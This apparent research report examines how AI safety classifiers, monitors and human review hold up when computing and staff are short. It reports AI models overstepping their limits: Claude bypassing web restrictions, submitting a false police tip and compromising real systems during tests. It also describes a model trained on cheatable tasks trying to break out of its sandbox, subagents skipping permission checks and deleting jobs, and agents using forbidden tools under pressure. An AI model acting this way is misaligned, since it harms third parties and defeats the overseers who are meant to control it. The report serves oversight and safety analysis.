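| all day | 10,000 | 10 |

Failing closed keeps the last column at 1.70 or below, since the classifier checks any blocked action that the agent retries later. When outages take up 1% of the time, failing open is only slightly worse, and the company would gain slightly more by cutting the classifier's miss rate from 17% to 16% than by ending the outages. Failing open becomes dangerous when outages are long or coincide with harmful actions.

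Failing closed delays about 100 of the company's actions a day, nearly all of them harmless. If the company sends them to human reviewers instead, at five minutes each, the reviews take 500 minutes in total. The ten-person team from the earlier example would need 50 minutes to clear the backlog from a 14-minute outage.

Both problems shrink when fewer actions need a check. In the earlier example from OpenAI, only 720 of 10,000 actions a day leave Codex's sandbox and need the reviewer. If the reviewer were unavailable 1% of the time, the outage would affect about 7 actions a day. The reviewer denies about 1% of what it sees, so failing open would let through about one action every two weeks that it would have denied. The sandbox also limits the agent through fixed restrictions on the machine, which work even when no model is available.

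### Checks that share resources with the agent

The calculation above assumes that outages come at random. If the check is down for the same 14.4 minutes while the agents are working at three times their average rate, 300 actions are affected instead of 100. Outages are likely to come at these busy times if the check and the agents run on the same hardware, because the agents' work overloads the check.

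The simple queue used earlier for a provider's servers shows how fast this gets worse. In that model, the chance that a check misses its deadline is

e^(−deadline × (1 − load) ÷ time without a queue),

where load is the share of capacity in use. The table assumes a check that takes a tenth of a second on average when there is no queue, and a deadline of one second.

| Load on the hardware | Checks that miss the deadline |
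|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7% |
| 80% | 14% |
| 90% | 37% |
| 95% | 61% |

A provider with many servers would do better than this, but its checks would still be late most often when it was busiest.

The agent's own calls survive a slowdown much better than its safety checks do, because programs usually wait longer for them. Claude Code waits up to ten minutes for a reply by default, whereas Copilot Studio waits only one second for an outside check. A product with both time limits would keep its agents running slowly while most of their checks timed out. If it also failed open, it would lose oversight before anything else, even though nobody had decided to cut it. A complete hardware failure is safer in this respect, because the agents stop too.

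Quotas can also stop safety checks from running when agents are busiest. On Enterprise plans and API accounts, the classifier's calls count toward the customer's own token usage, so agents can use so much of the allowance that too little is left for the checks, even when the provider has idle hardware. Claude Code then blocks the actions, but a product that failed open would run them unchecked.

Operators can reserve some capacity for safety checks, or give them priority over the agents' calls, so that the checks don't fail before the agents do. This is better than buying the check from a different provider, which makes its failures more independent of the agent's. Independent failures are useful in a backup model, but less useful in a check, because the agent can keep running while the check is down. If the agent and the check each fail 1% of the time, the agent runs without a working check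 about 0.99% of the time when their failures are independent, and never when they always fail together.

Anthropic's server-side checks run as part of the agent's ordinary calls, so if a call fails completely, the agent has no new action that needs checking. However, a response can still arrive without a verdict from the check, and Claude Code's limit of ten applies in that case.

### Failing open, failing closed and noticing the difference

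The main argument for failing open is that most of what a check examines is harmless, so blocking everything during an outage is certain to do damage in order to prevent something unlikely. Stopping can also be dangerous. If the check goes down while an agent is moving a database, blocking the remaining steps may leave the database unusable.

People notice when a check fails closed, an advantage that the arithmetic leaves out. On Amazon's Bedrock service, a customer's account may lack permission to use the classifier's model, and then every check fails until an administrator grants access. With Claude Code, an engineer finds out the first time a command needs approval. In a product that failed open, the agents would work normally and the company might run without a check for months. A check that everyone believes will be down 1% of the time could then be down all the time, the case shown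 in the last row of the table of harmful actions.

Operators who choose to fail open therefore need an alarm. Azure's note and LangWatch's warning log record that a check didn't run, but someone has to look at them. Acteon counts every failed check, whichever default the operator has chosen. *Control 1.8 Troubleshooting*, part of a guide to running Microsoft's agents in financial companies, covers bursts of server errors from the outside check when the setting is on "allow". If the agent serves a team or customers, the guide treats such a burst as an incident of the second-highest severity, even if no agent has done anything wrong.

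### Whether people switch off checks that block them

A common objection to failing closed is that people who can't work will turn the check off and leave it off, and there is good evidence that interruptions have this effect. Claw Times reports that OpenAI found its developers reacted to frequent approval requests by switching to Full Access (which removes the sandbox), writing rules that allowed whole categories of commands, or approving actions they didn't understand. As described earlier, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

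High usage can also discourage people from running a check. In *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a customer on OpenAI's forum asked whether Auto-review counted against usage limits and whether it could be disabled.

All of this concerns checks that were working. No one seems to have published figures on how many people change their settings during an outage, or how many change them back. Anthropic and OpenAI could probably find out from their own records. An outage blocks far more harmless work than a working classifier does, so the temptation to change settings is stronger, but outages usually end within hours.

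In the example above, failing open leaves 1% of actions unchecked. Failing closed leaves more unchecked if it leads the owners of more than 1% of the agents to switch off the check for good. It therefore matters who can switch the check off. Anthropic tells users that they don't need to change anything during a brief classifier outage, and it lets administrators block the mode that skips all checks. With that mode blocked, an engineer who leaves auto mode during an outage has to approve commands by hand or limit the agent to commands that a rule already allows.

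### Different defaults for different actions

An operator can set a different default for each use. tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (2026), a post on a software blog, recommends weighing the harm from a missed block against the harm from a false outage in each case, since an agent that handles payments and a chat for brainstorming need different treatment. It also suggests falling back on a check that needs less computing when the main one fails, such as a search for forbidden patterns, a stored verdict on a repeated request, or a small classifier on the operator's own machine.

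Claude Code already works partly in this way, since its written rules and exemptions settle many actions without the classifier. When the classifier has allowed a connection to a particular network address, Claude Code reuses that verdict until new content enters the conversation. Anthropic says this avoids repeated checks, but it would also let some connections proceed during a short outage.

A check that uses less compute will miss more than the full one, and a stored verdict may be wrong if the circumstances have changed. Those risks are acceptable for an edit the engineer can undo from a saved copy. Before a payment or a database deletion, waiting 14 minutes for the classifier nearly always does less harm than the mistake would.

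## Whether AI companies cut oversight when resources are short

Default settings determine what happens in the minutes when a check fails, but over longer periods oversight also depends on how AI companies divide their chips and engineers between safety work, new models and paying customers. Critics say companies give safety work lower priority when chips and engineers are scarce. Much of the argument concerns the companies' own use of agents, because they run their newest models internally before releasing them.

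### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never got close to the promised 20%.

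Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. That summer, after five US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge, Altman said it would give at least 20% of its computing to "safety efforts across the entire company".

Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, wrote in January 2026 that the company's computing had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025. If the first pledge meant a fifth of the machines running in 2023, it came to 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of what OpenAI ran two years later. The second pledge is a different promise and could involve far more computing. But "safety efforts" might include the filters on ChatGPT, so OpenAI could keep it without giving anything extra to research on controlling future models. The company doesn't appear to have published figures showing whether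 it kept either promise.

Leike's complaint is the most direct evidence that a safety team did not get the computing it needed because supply was short. However, his team did research on future models and did not monitor OpenAI's existing products, so the complaint is much weaker evidence that companies cut oversight of agents already in use.

### Shorter safety tests

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days for safety tests that had once taken months. Testers of GPT-4 had six months in 2023, while some testers of a later model, o3, had less than a week. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to release models ahead of competitors, so the shortage was of time rather than chips. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, also said it had relatively little time with o3.

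OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation is a fair explanation for tests with fixed questions, which a computer can run thousands of times in an evening, but a less convincing one for the work of testers looking for behaviour nobody has anticipated.

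In the same month, OpenAI said it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but only after announcing the change and judging that it would not meaningfully add to the risk. Critics have a similar complaint about Anthropic. In a list summarised in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode says that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop, whatever competitors did, if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

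Neither company seems to publish how many days its testers get, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests have become longer or shorter since 2025. Outside evaluators do have better access than they did in 2025. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from agents working inside the companies. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and that Anthropic has no veto over their risk analysis.

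Anthropic could still remove confidential details. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that its evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but that the company redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Although the evaluators saw a great deal, commercial secrecy limited what the public could check.

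### METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It argues that the company's models probably can't do much harm in secret, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm if one tried. Anthropic rated the overall risk of catastrophe as low, up from very low in February.

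METR published its opinion in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They relied much less on the safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave well. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

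METR's review was fairly light. It was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and was done before METR's staff received wider access. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but didn't remove anything. METR criticised the monitoring and the evidence for it, but does not appear to have blamed a lack of reviewers or computing.

A low risk rating that depends on a model's limited abilities becomes less reassuring with each new model. If the next one is better at hiding what it does, keeping the same rating will require better monitoring. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the danger from AI that speeds up AI research, reached a similar conclusion in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

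### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described four kinds of behaviour by Claude that staff did not intend. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link shorteners to get past limits on its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the effects were minimal, and that it had told every agency involved and briefed the White House.

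Fortune and other outlets reported one of these cases in more detail. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip went to spam, so it seems to have done little damage. The police called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable".

The company went two months without noticing that its agent had sent a form through a police website. A faster review afterwards would have found the form sooner but not prevented it from being sent. Preventing that would have required a check before the agent acted, such as the approval rules described earlier.

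Anthropic mostly blames what it calls persistence, meaning that Claude looks for a way around an obstacle instead of stopping when it can't finish a task as set. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, adds that the company thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that their agents stopped overstepping once the request stated what they could touch. No published account seems to attribute the police incident, or the delay in finding it, to a shortage of reviewers or computing.

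### Where Anthropic does describe a strain on review

Two of Anthropic's other accounts do mention such a strain. The first concerns more serious incidents, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, in which several of its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

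Anthropic found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it used an AI agent for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The search missed some relevant records, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them, from January.

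Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude read the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. At five minutes each, that reading would take 380 people a year, so Anthropic had no practical way to do it with people alone. This meant relying mostly on Claude to find Claude's own mistakes. The search found no further incidents as serious as the earlier four.

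The second account, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), is the clearest statement by any company that its oversight couldn't keep up. It concerns training environments, which are practice tasks that automatically reward a model for good results. A model can learn to cheat on a flawed task, for example by fooling the scoring program without doing the work. Anthropic's automated checks flagged tasks that might be flawed, but people had to judge them. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than its system could vet them, and faults appeared faster than it could fix them. Reviewers also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

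Anthropic suspects that the flawed tasks it failed to remove contributed to the July incidents. To test this, its researchers trained a model on 80 environments known to allow cheating, then put it through simulated security tests. The model tried to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less.

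This is good evidence that training on many flawed tasks can make a model dangerous. The effect of a smaller number of flawed tasks mixed with sound ones, as in Anthropic's ordinary training, is less clear, and the link to the July incidents is still the company's hypothesis. If that hypothesis is right, too little review during training may cause harm months later, even in a deployment that has enough reviewers.

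### Safety measures that cost companies something

Anthropic responded to this backlog in April 2026 by freezing all changes to its production training environments for about a month and rebuilding the system that checks them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments and returned them to training only after fixing them. In February, it had also discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of cheating.

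That spring Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. Teams had to meet set criteria before they could return to their earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Chips were so scarce at the time that Anthropic was rationing subscribers' usage, which makes the move the strongest evidence against the claim that companies always cut safety first. But Anthropic also had a commercial motive, because outages were driving customers away and reliability work would help to keep them. The company doesn't say how many of the 150 worked on each of the three areas.

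After the July incidents, Anthropic paused its external security tests of unreleased models and, for a shorter time, its internal ones. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Some were still paused at the end of August because nobody had yet reviewed them by hand. This is a large-scale example of failing closed, since Anthropic delayed training when review fell behind instead of skipping the review.

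In October, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could check its safeguards. This reduces one risk but has drawbacks for safety as well as speed. Anthropic found several of these behaviours through tests on the live internet, and a model may act differently on an imitation of the web.

Companies have also held models back. Anthropic limited Mythos to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, and waited until it had stronger safeguards before releasing Fable 5, the same model with more of its answers blocked. Amodei lists the delay among safety measures that he says cost the company commercially, along with strict filters on biological questions and support for California's AI safety law. He thinks this list far outweighs Calvin's. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial, but believes other considerations left Anthropic little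 choice in several cases. Limited capacity could be one of them, since a company that is short of chips gives up less by keeping a large model from the public. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* mentions another internal model, Model 2, that Anthropic has no plans to release. The article doesn't establish whether safety is the reason, so this may not be a sacrifice for safety.

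### How much of the agents' work companies monitor

OpenAI and Anthropic both run automated monitors over their own agents. METR estimated that between 75% and 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from its stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). METR also found weaknesses in the system. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes.

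Anthropic monitors some kinds of agent work in full and samples others at well under 1%, so its coverage is harder to reduce to one number. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's risk report, says about half of the text from Anthropic's agent programs passes through the more thorough of two monitors at some point. Later in August, the company said it had extended monitoring to most of its other internal agents.

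These percentages aren't comparable, because OpenAI's is the share its system could examine and Anthropic's is the share one monitor did examine. Still, both are far more than people could read themselves, which is good evidence that these companies haven't abandoned oversight of their own agents.

At the end of Anthropic's process, software removes likely false alarms and researchers receive about 50 cases a week. If each takes an hour, that is a little more than one person's working week. Anthropic doesn't appear to say whether only about 50 cases pass the filters or whether researchers only have time for that many, so it is unclear whether it has enough reviewers.

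In one lapse, an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive group of computers. Old instructions caused the agent to start subagents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of other computing jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs had disappeared. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very probably have stopped the subagents from skipping their checks.

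### What companies publish about safety spending

The simplest way to find out whether AI companies cut back on safety work during a shortage would be to compare the share of computing it received before and during the shortage. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI do not appear to publish that share, or the share of their staff who work on safety. Anthropic's filing separates computing costs for research from computing costs for serving customers, but the published totals don't show how much of the research money went to safety.

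Figures on staff are just as scarce. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the group working on the risks of very advanced AI had shrunk from about 30 people to about 16. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record. The other notable figure comes from Anthropic's temporary move of 150 engineers.

Companies would have trouble agreeing on what counts as safety work, because some research, such as making a model follow instructions more reliably, improves both safety and sales. But a company could choose one definition and use it to report the share of its resources that goes to safety every quarter. Outsiders could then see whether that share fell during a shortage like the one in early 2026.

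### How margins shrink without anyone cutting them

Safety researchers in older industries would expect oversight to weaken in a shortage even if no manager ordered it. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, explained why in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He described an organisation working within three limits. Beyond one it goes bankrupt, beyond another its staff have more work than they can do, and beyond the third it has accidents. Managers save money to avoid bankruptcy, workers save effort to avoid overload, and both kinds of saving push the organisation towards accidents.

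People usually know their budget and workload, but they don't know exactly the point at which accidents begin. Layers of protection make that point harder to see, because when one layer fails, the others usually prevent harm. Each cut therefore seems harmless until several layers are weak at once.

*The ETTO Principle* (Erik Hollnagel, 2009) describes the same pressure on individuals as an efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. People rarely have time to be as thorough as the rules assume, so they take shortcuts, such as trusting that someone else will check later, and most of the time they are right. Suppose 90 of every 100 warnings about training environments are false alarms. A busy reviewer who dismisses all 100 is right 90 times but lets ten flawed environments through.

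In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to launch the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle came back safely, they treated the damage as an acceptable risk, and that damage became the standard for judging the next flight. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She found that the schedule and budget had gradually changed what everyone thought was normal, and that NASA's managers had not knowingly broken the rules to keep to their schedule.

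Growth alone can produce the same drift in monitoring. Suppose agents do a million tasks a week and people read 50 of them, or one in 20,000. If the number of tasks triples in a year while the review team and the oversight budget stay the same size, people will read one in 60,000. A report that gave only the number of tasks read each week would show no decline.

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on traffic from outside contractors who were rating its models' answers. About 50,000 people had about 133 million exchanges in that time. The gap went unnoticed because the setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have caught. When Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept, it found no worrying misuse.

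Anthropic hasn't said that work pressure caused this, and an ordinary settings mistake would explain it just as well. These theories are hard to apply to AI companies because outsiders know the companies mostly from short accounts written after something went wrong, whereas Rasmussen, Hollnagel and Vaughan had detailed studies of how people actually worked. With so little detail, almost any lapse can be made to look like drift. The theories are more useful as a reason to measure oversight relative to workload than as proof that a shortage caused any particular failure.

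### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed legal duty of human oversight. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, lending and the operation of critical infrastructure. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly
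- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore or reverse its decisions
- stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state.

Article 26 also requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For some systems that identify people by face or other biometric features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as border control.

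The Act doesn't set a maximum number of decisions per reviewer or a minimum time for each. Under manual approval, the fleet of 200 agents described earlier would produce about 5,200 approval requests an hour. A regulator could reasonably argue that one person handling all of them isn't providing effective oversight, but would have to rely on the Act's general wording. Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to be resilient to faults and lists backups or fail-safe plans as one way to do this, but it doesn't specify whether an agent must stop when its safety check is unavailable.

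These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses. An amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The European Commission proposed the delay because the technical standards for companies to follow weren't ready. Until the new dates, Article 14 doesn't require operators in Europe to show that their reviewers can cope.

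Most coding agents will fall outside Article 14 even then, because writing software is not on the list of high-risk uses. California's SB 53, the law that Amodei mentioned, is more relevant to the companies' internal agents. Since January 2026 it has required large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from using their models internally, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Such incidents are defined mainly by deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so a company would almost certainly not have to report a false police tip that went to spam.

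## Whether agents behave less safely when resources are short

A safety check that catches the same share of harmful actions all year still lets more through if agents attempt more of them during a shortage. In the earlier example, a classifier that missed 17% of harmful actions let through 1.7 of the ten attempted each day. If attempts doubled during a shortage, it would let through 3.4 a day. Researchers have studied whether agents overuse a shared resource, take forbidden shortcuts when the permitted route fails, and make more mistakes after a failed attempt.

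### Fishing from a shared lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents, all running on the same model, fish in one lake. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, then see each other's catches and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. A run succeeds if the fish last 12 months.

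The agents can take half the stock each month without shrinking it, so a full lake supports 10 tons per agent. If every agent takes just 11 tons a month, the lake starts the second, third and fourth months with 90, 70 and 30 tons, and the agents empty it in the fourth month.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the lake and on two similar problems, a pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 53.3% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 46.7%. Most models never succeeded, and many used up the resource in the first month.

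These models are now old, and even at the time the results depended on the set-up. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated only the fishing version, with three runs for most models. GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-V3 lasted all 12 months every time. The smaller GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month, but lasted all 12 when its prompt gave the sustainable limit and explained that the stock would shrink if everyone exceeded it.

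*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tests a harder version with eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each agent needs seven units of fish a round and drops out permanently if its catch and savings can't cover that. In two of the three conditions, the lake's capacity shrinks during the run.

| Supply of fish | Runs that lasted 12 rounds with anyone left | Runs in which nobody starved |
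|---|---|---|
| ample | 72.5% | 52.5% |
| shrinking, but just enough if agents save early | 20% | 5% |
| shrinking to less than five agents need | 20% | 0% |

The middle row is the most informative because the agents could have avoided starvation by saving while fish were plentiful. They almost never did. In the last row, the lake alone could not feed all five agents by the end.

Rehm also let agents write rules and vote on them. This helped when fish were ample but made almost no difference when they were scarce. Agents often proposed removing a member to save the rest, but they passed only 1.6% of such proposals when the ballot showed who would be removed. An operator short of capacity has an easier job because it can pause some of its agents without a vote.

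Under the worst shortage, a reserve of 100 units raised the share of runs in which nobody starved from 2.5% to 27.5%. Letting the models reason longer had the same effect, mainly because they then agreed to remove members. But more reasoning doesn't reliably help. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which reasoning models were more likely to free-ride on others' cooperation.

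### Crowding onto one server

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tests current models in a setting closer to a real deployment. Each agent had one job to finish and chose between two simulated servers. In the main test, nine jobs remained with one round to go. Server A could finish six jobs and server B could finish two. A status report still showed A as down, but every agent also saw a record of A completing a job in the previous round.

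Nearly every agent running on GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 or Claude Opus 5.5 chose server A. Their groups finished about six of the eight possible jobs, while server B went unused. Agents running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured B, the smaller server, and their groups finished 4.88 jobs on average. If each agent had chosen at random, with a 74% chance of picking A, groups would have averaged 7.40 jobs.

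When everyone chooses A, the number of jobs lost unnecessarily is

min(jobs, rounds × (A + B)) − min(jobs, rounds × A),

where A and B are the servers' capacities. With nine jobs and one round left, this is 8 − 6 = 2. With two rounds left it is 9 − 9 = 0, because A can finish everything. Crowding therefore costs nothing when there is capacity or time to spare.

The agents crowded together because they ran the same model on the same text. When Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a different random number, without saying what it was for, Sol's average rose to 7.38 jobs and Gemini's to 7.42, much as jitter spreads out retries. Luna and Haiku still chose A almost every time.

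Asking agents to be considerate also has limited effect. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, had five agents request computing from a server with 20 units to give out per round. If the requests exceeded 20, each agent received

its request × (20 ÷ total requests)².

Five agents get 4 units each if they each ask for 4, but only 2 each if they ask for 8. The agents still asked for too much in total, even when their prompts put staying within the limit ahead of their own work. This is a good reason to give each agent a fixed quota, which an operator can enforce in its own software.

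Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, argues that more sophisticated agents overload a resource more often when it can serve fewer than about half of them at once. The evidence is weak, partly because the experiment used only seven agents running on six very small models, the largest with 410 million parameters. The simplest agents did best under scarcity, but they requested access at exactly the average rate the resource could support, while the more sophisticated agents were not given its capacity.

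In the server experiments, the agents lost work, but overuse becomes a safety problem if it takes resources from a safety check. This happens, for example, when agents use up the token allowance that their own action classifier needs.

### Forbidden tools under pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether pressure makes agents less safe. Its 979 scenarios cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (an AI system copying itself or gaining resources without permission). In each scenario, the agent has a task and two simulated tools that could complete it. One tool is safe, and the instructions forbid the other and explain the harm it would do.

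The safe tool always returns an error, with a note that the fault lies in the system behind it and not in the agent's request. The agent then receives up to 12 messages of increasing urgency, the last of them from senior executives. The messages apply one of six kinds of pressure:

- a deadline
- financial losses
- a shortage of computing, memory or tool calls
- a threat to replace or restrict the agent
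- an offer of more power
- a suggestion that nobody is watching closely.

At the most severe shortage level, the agent has one tool call and less than 1% of its processing power left. The score is the share of scenarios in which the agent uses the forbidden tool at any point.

| Model | No pressure | Under pressure | Under pressure, forbidden tool has a harmless-sounding name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
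| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

The rate rose for every model, with the smallest increases, 8 to 9 percentage points, for o4-mini, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six kinds of pressure raised the rate, so a shortage of resources was one trigger among several. The models recognized the rule, answering in over 99% of cases that they were not allowed to use the forbidden tool. General ability was a poor predictor of how well a model resisted pressure.

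The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of pressure, because an agent under pressure has up to 156 turns in which to misbehave, compared with 12 in the test without pressure. If pressure had no effect, GPT-4o would have the same 4.7% chance of using the forbidden tool in every block of 12 turns. Over 13 blocks, it would use the tool at least once in 1 − 0.953^13 = 46.5% of scenarios, almost exactly its score under pressure. For o3, the same calculation gives 25%, well above its actual 10.5% under pressure.

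This calculation overcorrects, because a model that resists in one block will probably resist the same scenario in the next. It also gives Gemini 2.0 Flash only 39%, half its actual score. GPT-4o made more than 90% of its forbidden calls immediately after a pressure message, which suggests the messages mattered. But the simulation sends a new message whenever an agent gives up, so some messages were also requests to resume a task the agent had sensibly abandoned. A fair test would give a control group the same number of turns and reminders without the pressure.

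Nothing real was at stake, and a model may have recognised that. The scores are too low if it behaved well because it suspected a test, but too high if it treated the scenario as fiction and saw no harm in using the forbidden tool. The jump in the table's last column is worrying either way, because the instructions still explained the harm. Models that avoided the tool mostly because of its alarming name might miss the danger of a tool with an ordinary name.

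A safe tool that keeps failing for reasons outside the agent's control imitates an outage fairly well. But real outages end, and an agent can often wait or ask someone. Few agents have a forbidden tool that does exactly what the broken one did, and a permission check may block those that do from using it. The scores therefore measure how inclined a model is to use the forbidden tool, not how often a deployment would suffer harm. The inclination is real enough, since Claude worked around restrictions on real websites in the incidents Anthropic disclosed in October 2026.

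### Pressure tests from 2026

No one seems to have published PropensityBench results for the models of late 2026, but researchers have run other pressure tests this year. *EAIR* (2026) put ten models in a simulated company where agents dealt with customers under a shared spending cap of $40 a quarter. An agent could approve up to $20 by itself. In the strong-pressure condition, managers sent warnings when the agents' performance fell short.

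The agents exceeded the cap in 48 of 60 runs. Average spending rose about 15%, from $62.83 under mild pressure to $71.96 under strong pressure. Several models broke the rules in every run at both levels, so stronger pressure could not raise their rate of violations. In 47 of the 48 runs that exceeded the cap, several agents made payments that were each allowed but together went over it. This looks more like the overfishing of the shared lake than like an agent giving in to its manager, and software that tracked total spending could have prevented it.

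*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) reports that agents' behaviour also drifted during long travel-planning tasks when nobody applied pressure. If so, a researcher who compares the start of a task with the end could mistake ordinary drift for a response to pressure. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) avoids this by comparing each group under economic pressure with a matched control group. It also gives a separate score, 1.000, when neither group has violations, which distinguishes models that follow the rules in both groups from those that break them in both.

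### Mistakes after a failed attempt

Yang, who argues that a failed attempt left in an agent's context misleads the next one, treats a task as a chain of T steps that must all succeed. On the first attempt, each step fails with probability ε₀, so the attempt succeeds with probability p₀ = (1 − ε₀)^T. After a failure, the error rate per step rises to ε₁ and the chance of success falls to p₁ = (1 − ε₁)^T. The chance of succeeding within K attempts is

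1 − (1 − p₀) × (1 − p₁)^(K−1).

For the coding agent mentioned earlier, which solved 76.1% of tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three, the formula gives

0.812 = 1 − 0.239 × (1 − p₁)²,

so p₁ is 11.3%. If a task has eight steps, as Yang assumes, the error rate per step rises from 3.4% to 23.9%, about seven times as high.

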